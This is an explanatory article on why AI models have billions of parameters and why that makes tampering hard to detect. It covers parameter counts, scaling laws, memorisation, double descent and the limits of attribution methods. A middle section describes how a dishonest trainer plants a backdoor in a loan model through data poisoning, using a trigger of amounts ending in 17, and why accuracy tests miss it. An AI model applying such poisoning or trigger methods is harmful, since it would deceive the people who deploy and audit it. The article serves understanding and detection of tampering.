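# Why AI models have billions of parameters, and why that makes faults and tampering hard to find

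## What a parameter is and what it means to tamper with a model

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, also called weights, are the fixed numbers used in those calculations. A training procedure sets them automatically from examples. Most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are neural networks, with thousands to trillions of parameters. Tampering with a model means deliberately changing the model, its training data or its training process so that it behaves differently without the user's knowledge. How hard tampering is to notice depends a good deal on what a parameter is and how it gets its value.

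### How a network computes and how training sets it

The usual teaching example is the recognition of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. A University of Washington lesson first lays the 28 rows end to end to make a list of 784 numbers. The beginners' tutorial for TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, then sets up a small network that takes this list and returns ten scores, one for each digit.

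Between the input and the scores sits a "hidden" layer of 128 units, or neurons. Every unit multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds one more number called a bias (biases count as parameters too). If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero instead. In symbols:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The result is the unit's activation. Each of the ten output units computes a weighted sum of the 128 activations in the same way, but without setting negative results to zero. Each sum is the score for one digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. After training, the parameters stay the same for every image, while the network computes new activations for each one.

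The second layer would be pointless without the cut at zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without the cut the two layers together could do nothing that a single layer of 7,850 parameters could not. With the cut, a hidden unit contributes to the answer for some images and not for others, so the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the picture.

Training starts from random weights. On the first image in the tutorial, a 5, the untrained network gives the right answer a probability of 4.4%, which is worse than a blind guess among ten digits. The training program measures the error by a quantity called the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is 3.12 for this image; it would be about 2.3 for a blind guess and zero for complete certainty. The program then works out, for every parameter, how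 much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone moved slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input. Each parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The tutorial uses a refinement that adapts the step size to each parameter. The program averages the loss over a batch of 32 images, makes one round of corrections, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through the 60,000 training images takes 1,875 rounds, and the program makes five passes, or 9,375 rounds. The finished network classifies 97.8% of the 10,000 test images correctly and gets about 218 wrong.

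No one decides what a particular weight is for. Its final value is a random starting number plus thousands of small corrections, and the size of each correction depended on the values of the other weights at the time.

### Counting the parameters

The digit classifier has few enough parameters to count by hand. Each of the 128 hidden units has 784 weights and a bias, which makes 100,480 parameters. Each of the ten output units has 128 weights and a bias, which adds another 1,290, for a total of 101,770.

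Language models use a design called the transformer. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. Every layer of the transformer then revises the lists in two stages:

- Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. It uses four square grids of weights, each as wide and as tall as the model's width, so it needs 4 × width² parameters.
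- A feed-forward stage treats each token separately, much as the digit classifier treats an image. Its hidden layer is four times the model's width, so the grids of weights leading into and out of it hold 4 × width² parameters each, or 8 × width² together.

Adding the stages gives the rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each layer holds about 12 times the square of the width, or 1.8 billion parameters, so 96 layers hold about 174 billion. The word table, which stores 12,288 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, adds 0.6 billion. A smaller table for the position of each token in the text adds 25 million. The total is 174.6 billion, compared with the published figure of 175.0 billion.

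The word table is negligible here, but not in small models. In the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, the word table makes up nearly a third of the 125 million parameters.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which is about 94,000 rounds of correction. That is only ten times as many as the digit classifier received, but each round adjusted 175 billion parameters. Someone who read one parameter a second without stopping would finish the digit classifier in 28 hours and GPT-3 in about 5,500 years. Developers accept such sizes because larger models perform better.

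### Why a parameter is not like a line of code

Reading speed is the lesser problem. Suppose a bank's programmer writes a rule to reject any loan application in which the repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income. The line has a purpose, and a reviewer can check it against the bank's lending policy. If somebody has secretly added an exception for one surname, the reviewer can see it and ask why it is there.

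Now suppose the reviewer opens the digit classifier's file and finds that the weight from pixel 402 to hidden unit 57 is 0.0371. The reviewer has no policy to check this number against. If it were 0.0412 instead, nobody could tell from the number whether something had gone wrong, because nobody intended it to have either value. The program that trains the network is readable, and the tutorial's version is only a couple of dozen lines long, but it specifies only the shape of the network and the correction procedure. The same code run on different examples produces a different network, possibly a harmful one, and a reviewer who checked only the code would approve both.

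The contrast has limits. A skilled programmer can hide malicious behavior in source code, and many buyers of ordinary software never see the source. Parameters can also sometimes be understood. The University of Washington lesson trains a second digit classifier whose first layer slides 32 small grids of nine weights across the image, and plots of these grids show that they detect edges. The lesson doesn't plot the weights of later layers because there are too many to examine. The next such layer has 18,496 parameters, about a ten-millionth of GPT-3's total.

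*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks and terminology from the US standards agency NIST, concludes that because machine-learning systems are statistical and based on data, they also face attacks that traditional software does not. An attacker who can influence the examples a model learns from can influence its behaviour without changing any code.

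### The bank and the outside firm

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a loan model. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns a decision to approve or reject. The bank tests the delivered model on past applications that it kept out of the training data, and the model makes the right decision often enough to pass.

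Snoogle, however, has built in a backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain condition is met. The input pattern or condition that activates it is called the trigger. If a customer changes the last digits of the requested amount in the right way, the model approves the loan regardless of the rest of the application. Snoogle can then sell rejected customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to use. A trigger can be a fixed pattern, such as any amount ending in 17, or a secret rule that gives each customer a different small change to make.

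One way to plant the fixed kind is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data. Snoogle invents some applicants with poor finances, gives each a requested amount ending in 17, and labels them all "approve". Ordinary training then teaches the model to approve applicants who request such amounts. An outsider who supplied some of the data could do the same without Snoogle's knowledge. So could the maker of an earlier model that Snoogle fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples. Snoogle can also alter the parameters directly.

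The bank's accuracy check is very unlikely to catch this. If one genuine application in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including one. If it did include one, the result would look like one of the many wrong decisions that any loan model makes.

The bank would struggle to detect tampering for three separate reasons, which people often confuse. The model may have too many parameters to understand. There are too many possible applications to test: 80 ages, 200,000 incomes and 100,000 loan amounts already make more than a trillion combinations, before names and addresses. And Snoogle knows how banks test models, so it can choose a trigger that the tests will miss. The bank can face some of these difficulties without the others. A loan model with five inputs might need only a few thousand parameters, but the bank would still face a trillion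 combinations and a dishonest supplier. An honest mistake by Snoogle could also go unnoticed among the parameters and the untested applications, but nobody would have arranged for the tests to miss it.

### A changed input and a changed model

Tampering is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that an untampered model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images of stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs, although nobody had interfered with the systems themselves.

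A customer could try this on an honestly trained loan model by looking for small changes to the application that would get it approved. The changed application may look just like one of Snoogle's, since in both cases a few altered digits turn a rejection into an approval. The cases differ in the state of the model before the application was changed.

| | Untampered model | Model with a backdoor |
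|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | Decision at the model's normal accuracy | Practically always the same decision |
| Application altered on purpose | Adversarial example: a wrong decision, if the customer finds a change that works | Triggered input: the decision that the attacker planted |

The NIST glossary calls any altered input that makes a model misbehave an adversarial example, and Goldwasser and colleagues also use the term for inputs that trigger a backdoor. The narrower sense, which excludes backdoor triggers, is more useful for the bank because the two problems have different culprits and remedies. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may stumble on an adversarial example, but using their backdoors requires a secret key that only the dishonest trainer and its friends hold. They add that a training method guaranteed to protect against adversarial examples doesn't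 protect the bank from a trainer who cheats, since the trainer can deliver a backdoored model that looks exactly like one trained honestly with that method.

Tampering does not always involve a trigger, either. Snoogle could train the model to reject everyone from one district. That behaviour would show in ordinary use, and the bank could find it by comparing decisions across districts.

### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

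The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. To measure it for the loan model, a researcher who knows the trigger takes 1,000 applications that the model rejects, changes each amount to end in 17, and counts the approvals. If the model approves 970, the rate is 97%. The rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, because a model that approves every application also has a rate of 100%, but the bank would quickly notice the bad approvals.

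What an inspector can do depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the bank can only query the model, for instance because Snoogle keeps it on its own computers and returns decisions over the internet. With white-box access, the bank has the model itself and can read every parameter and activation and run any query. Security researchers more often use these terms for what the attacker knows, as Vassilev and colleagues do, with "gray-box" for the cases in between. In work on detection, the terms describe the inspector's access.

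A detector usually gives each model, or each input, a score for how suspicious it looks. Researchers summarise how well it works with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of tampered cases that the detector catches against the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two tampered models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a tampered model with a clean one. The tampered model scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

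A detector with a high AUC can still disappoint in practice, because AUC doesn't account for how rare tampering is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one model in a thousand is tampered with. It will flag about 51 of every thousand models, and on average only about one of those will have been tampered with.

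## Why models are given so many parameters

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and running the finished model requires memory for all N parameters. Developers accept these demands because larger models predict text better and hold more facts. Theorists have added two more general reasons, based on how networks fit their training data, but both apply better to image classifiers than to today's language models.

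### Prediction error falls as models grow

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that covers both size and data:

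L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

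The 2022 constants were wrong, although the paper's main advice survived. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

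With the data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives these losses:

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 0.404 | 2.297 |
| 7 billion | 0.182 | 2.074 |
| 70 billion | 0.081 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 0.037 | 1.929 |

Each tenfold increase in size still helps, but by less than half as much as the one before.

Size can also be a poor way to spend a budget. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives:

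Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Chinchilla gains more from the extra data than it loses by being smaller. In practice, it also beat Gopher and even a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. The 2020 paper had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter.

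Developers no longer follow that advice. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the published figures for 257 models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. The 20-token rule minimises only the cost of training, but a small model is also cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users will train one for much longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens for each.

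The formula is also in some doubt. In their own runs, on models of at most 778 million parameters, Huang and colleagues found that adding the size and data terms left about three times the error of a version in which the larger term dominates. In that version, whichever of size and data is scarcer limits the model, so extra parameters help most when data is plentiful. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found, for each of four published sets of training runs, different constants that fit at least as well as the standard method's choice. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, these rival fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts for very large models, but the runs themselves still show that loss falls with size.

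### Facts take up room

A model can do many sums and form many sentences by applying general rules, but names and dates mostly follow no rule. To recall them without looking them up, the model must store them in its parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can store by training small transformers on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, which were drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Because there is no pattern to learn, a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by memorising some of it.

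If the trained model gives a sequence probability p, a compression program using the model can store it in −log₂ p bits. The saving compared with 704 bits is the amount memorised. The researchers added up the savings over the training set and repeated the experiment with larger sets until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter.

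Across all sizes, the models stored an average of 3.51 bits of memorised content per parameter when the parameters were 16-bit numbers, and 3.83 bits when they were 32-bit numbers. Most of the bits in a parameter evidently do not store memorised content. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because training may not find the best way to store the information.

Other experiments give lower figures:

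- Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises, is about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a finished model and trained on its own.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits in small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

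The figure therefore depends on the material and the training, but in every experiment that varied the number of parameters, capacity grew roughly in proportion to it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also summarises an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata in 100 passes through the data.

Even a trillion parameters could not hold a modern training set word for word. The constant E in the corrected formula corresponds to about 2.6 bits of unpredictable content per token. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, a model would have to store some 2,700 bits in each parameter to reproduce all its training text, or about 700 if those tokens came from four passes through the same text. Each parameter can hold perhaps 4 bits. Training must therefore keep what is common or useful and drop the rest, and a larger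 model can keep more.

### Double descent

According to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters can fit its training data perfectly, errors included, and then do badly on new data. In experiments with neural networks, the error on new examples first falls as parameters increase, then rises, as expected, to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. This point is called the interpolation threshold. Past it, the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

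A model with one parameter, w, shows why the peak occurs. Suppose it predicts w × x and is trained on one example, with x = 0.1, whose label is wrong by 0.5. To fit that label exactly, training must shift w by 5, so the prediction for a new example with x = 1 will be wrong by 5.

Adding a second input and a second parameter makes the prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training example now has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1, and many pairs of weights fit its wrong label exactly. In a simple model like this, training that starts with both weights at zero arrives at the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The bad label then shifts w₁ by about 0.05 and w₂ by about 0.5. For a new example with both inputs equal to 1, the error from the bad label is 0.54 instead of 5. The extra parameter lets the model fit the wrong label exactly with less error on other examples.

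*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports the effect in real networks. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% for a network 93 times the threshold size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from about 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0% for the largest network. The paper's explanation is that very large networks are easier to train and have many good solutions that training can reach.

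For networks trained on squared error, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) places the threshold where the number of parameters roughly equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs. A digit classifier with 60,000 training images and ten outputs would reach it at about 600,000 parameters, nearly six times as many as the TensorFlow tutorial's classifier has. The same paper notes that the peak shrinks or disappears when training includes a suitable penalty on complexity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always do better, and *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) describes the theory as well developed for linear models but incomplete for deep networks.

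Double descent explains why surplus parameters need not make a model worse. It explains the size of language models less well, because a model trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter is far from fitting them all. Morris and colleagues found the double descent peak in language models too, at the point where the information in the training set roughly equals the model's capacity, but current models are trained on far more data than that.

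By contrast, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains about 13 million bits of unpredictable content. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that would take up less than 0.05% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Fitting the data smoothly

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offer what they call a partial explanation for why models have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Fitting n training examples takes about n parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of values in each input. A function is smooth in this sense if a small change to the input can never change the output much. This is measured by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input, and a low constant limits what an adversarial example can do.

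For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, the result sets a minimum:

Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(n × d / p)

The 60,000 images of digits have 784 pixels each, so n × d is about 47 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network the size of the tutorial's, with 101,770 parameters, could not fit noisy labels on all of them with a Lipschitz constant below about 21. Lowering that minimum to 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

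The proof compares the chance that a single smooth function fits the data with the number of functions a model can represent. When inputs vary in d independent directions, with d large, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that it matches the random error in one label therefore shrinks exponentially as d grows, and the chance that it matches the errors in n labels shrinks exponentially with n × d. The number of noticeably different functions that a model with p parameters can represent grows roughly exponentially with p. Unless p is at least comparable to n × d, there are too few functions for any smooth one to be likely to fit.

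The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs have the property used in the first step of the proof, called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that have it. Gaussian noise in many dimensions is the standard example.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than the noise would justify.
- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the function, and the weights are not astronomically large.

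Real data may well break the first assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that on the order of n parameters may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a minimum for such cases that grows only as n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for the digit images and so hardly a constraint. Other researchers have strengthened the law by extending it from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

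Even where the law holds, having enough parameters is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one. A network with 47 million parameters could fit the digits smoothly, but ordinary training may produce one that doesn't. The law also explains little about language models, because they don't fit their training data exactly.

### How many parameters the finished model needs

An inspector receives the model after training. If many of its parameters helped only during training, the developer could in principle remove them first and hand over a smaller model.

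A smaller model can match a larger one if it is trained for longer. According to the corrected formula, a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would match Gopher's loss with less than a twentieth of the parameters and about twice the training computation. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times more data than the largest runs used to fit the formula. But developers often follow the same logic and train small models for longer.

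Another way is to use the same parameters more than once. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes a model that passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly. With 136 million parameters it almost equalled an ordinary transformer with 238 million, scoring a perplexity of 12.19 against 12.15. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better.)

But extra computation is not always a good substitute for size. Huang and colleagues fed the top layer's output for each token back into the input for the next. This improved the model about as much as adding 14% more parameters would, but training took 20% to 27% more computation. By their own formula, it would have been better to spend that computation on a larger ordinary transformer.

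Developers can also shrink a model after training it:

- **Pruning** deletes parameters that seem to matter little, usually with some retraining afterwards. If a hidden unit in the digit classifier outputs zero for every image, a developer can delete the unit and all its weights, and no answer on those images will change.
- **Distillation** trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one.
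- **Quantization** stores each parameter with fewer digits. Morris and colleagues mention language models that keep much of their usefulness at under 2 bits per parameter. Such a model cannot hold 3.5 bits of memorised content in each, so it was either not full to begin with or has forgotten something. The number of parameters stays the same.

Mixture-of-experts models save computation in a different way. Their layers contain many alternative groups of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few of them for each token. The French company Mistral announced one called Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Large 4 therefore has six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. According to Mistral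 AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), its predecessor had 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active.

The routing reduces the computation needed to run the model, but an inspector still has to examine all 1.05 trillion parameters. Different tokens use different experts, so any parameter can affect some answer.

A trained model may still need its surplus parameters, depending on what they were for. Some store facts, which the model will lose if it is pruned too far. Others keep the trained function smooth. Under Bubeck and Sellke's assumptions, cutting a network to a quarter of its parameters doubles the minimum Lipschitz constant if the network still fits the same data. Parameters that only made training easier are the best candidates for removal. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that, past the interpolation threshold, larger models can fit the data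 equally well while being more compressible, which suggests that training can use a large network to find a fairly simple function.

This doesn't help an inspector much. If a developer pruned 90% of the 12-billion-parameter model after training, someone reading one parameter a second would still need 38 years to read the rest. The inspector also can't ignore parameters that look superfluous, because a hidden unit that outputs zero for all 60,000 training images may still become active for an image that nobody has tried.

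## Decisions that depend on thousands of inputs at once

For most neural networks, nobody could describe the model's behaviour with a list of rules like the bank programmer's limit on loan repayments, because the effect of each input depends on many of the others and there are too many combinations to go through. An inspector who can't make sense of a model's billions of parameters therefore usually can't rely on such a list instead.

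### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, such as the words of a two-page document. An auditor looking for rules about two inputs has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to check. The numbers rise quickly for larger groups:

| Inputs in the rule | Possible groups | Time at one group per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days |
| 3 | 166 million | 5 years |
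| 4 | 41 billion | 1,300 years |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 260,000 years |
| Any number | about 10³⁰¹ | |

Recording the model's answer to every possible input is no easier. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ (50,000²⁰) different prompts of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. A computer that tried a trillion prompts a second would need about 10⁷⁴ years. Even the digit classifier can receive about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images, each with 784 pixels in any of 256 shades of grey.

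Some models with many inputs have rules that can be listed in full. A model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results has 1,000 rules, all of which can be read from its weights. Changing a particular input by a given amount always has the same effect on the output. Models like this, in which each input has its own separate effect, are called additive.

The cut at zero in each hidden unit means that neural networks are not additive. Their inputs interact, so the effect of a group differs from the sum of its members' separate effects. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" are both negative words, but together they make the sentence positive. A list that gives each word a fixed effect cannot represent this.

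### Dividing a decision among the inputs

Auditors usually explain only one decision at a time. An attribution method gives each input a score for how much it contributed to that decision. The most influential kind of score is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It was designed to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output.

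The method requires the output the model would give if it received only some of the inputs. For text, a program can replace the hidden words with blanks. For a loan application, it can average the output over the values that the hidden inputs might have had. If v(T) is the output when only the inputs in group T are visible, then revealing input i as well changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). This change can depend on T. For example, revealing "fails" may lower the review's score if "never" is hidden and raise it if "never" is visible.

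The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over every order in which the program could reveal the n inputs one by one:

φᵢ = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n × C(n−1, |T|))

The sum runs over all groups T that do not contain i. |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such groups of that size.

The exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ groups of inputs. That takes about a million runs of the model for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every combination only for problems with at most 25 inputs. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, instead estimates the scores from a sample of groups.

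Sampling avoids much of the computation, since each Shapley value is an average that a sample can estimate well. But even exact Shapley values for n inputs are only n numbers summarising 2ⁿ outputs, and two very different models can have the same values.

### Two models with the same scores

A shop's fraud check might have two inputs. The first is 1 if the customer's card is from abroad, and the second is 1 if the delivery address is abroad. The model outputs 1 to raise an alarm when exactly one input is 1, because a foreign card with a domestic address, or the reverse, looks suspicious.

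An auditor wants to explain the alarm for an order with a foreign card and a domestic address, written (1, 0). To hide a flag, the auditor averages over both of its values, treating all four kinds of order as equally common:

- With both flags hidden, the average output is 0.5.
- With only the card flag visible, the output is 1 or 0 depending on the address, so the average is 0.5.
- With only the address flag visible, the average is again 0.5.
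- With both flags visible, the output is 1.

Revealing either flag first changes nothing, and revealing the other then adds 0.5. Each flag comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 0.25.

Now consider an additive model:

output = 0.5 + 0.5 × card − 0.5 × address

It also outputs 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 on average. Revealing that the card is foreign adds 0.25, whether or not the address is visible, and revealing that the address is domestic adds another 0.25. The scores are identical to those of the fraud check, but the models agree on only one of the four orders:

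| Card abroad | Address abroad | Fraud check | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the customer changes the delivery address to one abroad, the fraud check's output drops to 0 and the additive model's output drops to 0.5. The auditor cannot predict from the original order's scores which drop will happen.

### What the scores cannot reveal

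Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a broad class of methods. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is additive, each input gets the score it would get if its part of the model stood alone.

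SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the output along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, which is also its average over the baseline. Because income is the only input, completeness forces its score to be zero. The score is zero whether the chance of approval is rising steeply, falling steeply or staying level at that income, as long as the model's outputs for other incomes keep the average at 60%. An auditor who concludes from the zero that income makes no difference to this applicant could therefore be wrong.

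In the theorem's test, an auditor uses the scores alone to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input, say "approval rises with income" or "approval falls with income". Whichever two behaviours the auditor picks, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with either one that receives any given score. Any rule for reading the scores must therefore fail on some models. A rule guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 80% of the time can be guaranteed to recognise falling ones at most 20% of the time, and an auditor could do as well by guessing without the scores.

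The proof assumes that the inputs can take more than a few values, that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a rich family of functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The two-flag fraud check is too simple for the theorem to apply, though it fails in a similar way.

A worst-case theorem doesn't settle whether the scores work on the networks that training usually produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range and compared the actual change in output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple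 tables of data, the plain slope of the output at the input could do better. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing.

One proposed remedy is to run the model again with an input changed. The shop's auditor can use a single query to find out how a foreign delivery address would affect the decision. This works well when the auditor knows which change to test, but the bank has no reason to test what happens when the requested amount ends in 17.

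Some inputs, such as income and credit limit, often rise and fall together. Two networks trained on the same data can then be about equally accurate while one relies mainly on income and the other on credit limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under such conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. An auditor therefore can't treat a change in the ranking after retraining as a sign of tampering by itself.

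### Searching for interactions

Scores for groups of inputs can separate models that scores for single inputs cannot. Kang and colleagues' method, also called SPEX, uses the fact that any function of n on/off inputs is a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of inputs. A term adds or subtracts a fixed number, depending on whether an even or odd number of the group's inputs are on. The two models in the fraud example become:

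Fraud check: 0.5 − 0.5 × (−1)^(card + address)

Additive model: 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1)^card + 0.25 × (−1)^address

Apart from the constant, the fraud check's only term is for the pair of flags. The additive model has one term for each flag and none for the pair.

With 1,000 inputs there are 10³⁰¹ terms, so SPEX depends on the assumption that nearly all of them are close to zero. This is called sparsity. The method also assumes that the large terms involve few inputs, usually fewer than five. To explain one decision, it works as follows:

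1. The program runs the model on many versions of the text with different words hidden. It chooses the versions so that the terms fall into 256 buckets and it can calculate the total of each bucket. If few terms are large, most buckets contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the runs with a fixed set of words switched between hidden and visible. This flips the sign of some terms and leaves others alone, depending on which words are in the group.
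3. After about 50 such switches, the pattern of flips in a bucket identifies the group behind its large term. The program reads the pattern with an error-correcting code from digital communications, which tolerates some interference from the small terms.
4. It subtracts the terms it has found and searches the buckets again, until it can find no more.

The program uses three independent sets of buckets, so explaining a single decision on a text of 467 to 973 words takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs of the model.

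To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues hid random parts of each text and compared the model's actual output with the recovered terms' prediction. The scores below are R² values, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The additive column gives the best result from methods that score each input separately.

| Task | Inputs per text | SPEX | Best additive method |
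|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Judging film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Answering questions that need counting or sums | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On the long reviews, SPEX needed an average of only 86 terms, which supports the sparsity assumption. But it still left 27% of the variation unexplained on those reviews and 45% on long passages with sums. SHAP scored −4.78 on the long reviews, far worse than guessing the average, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output rather than to predict it when words are missing.

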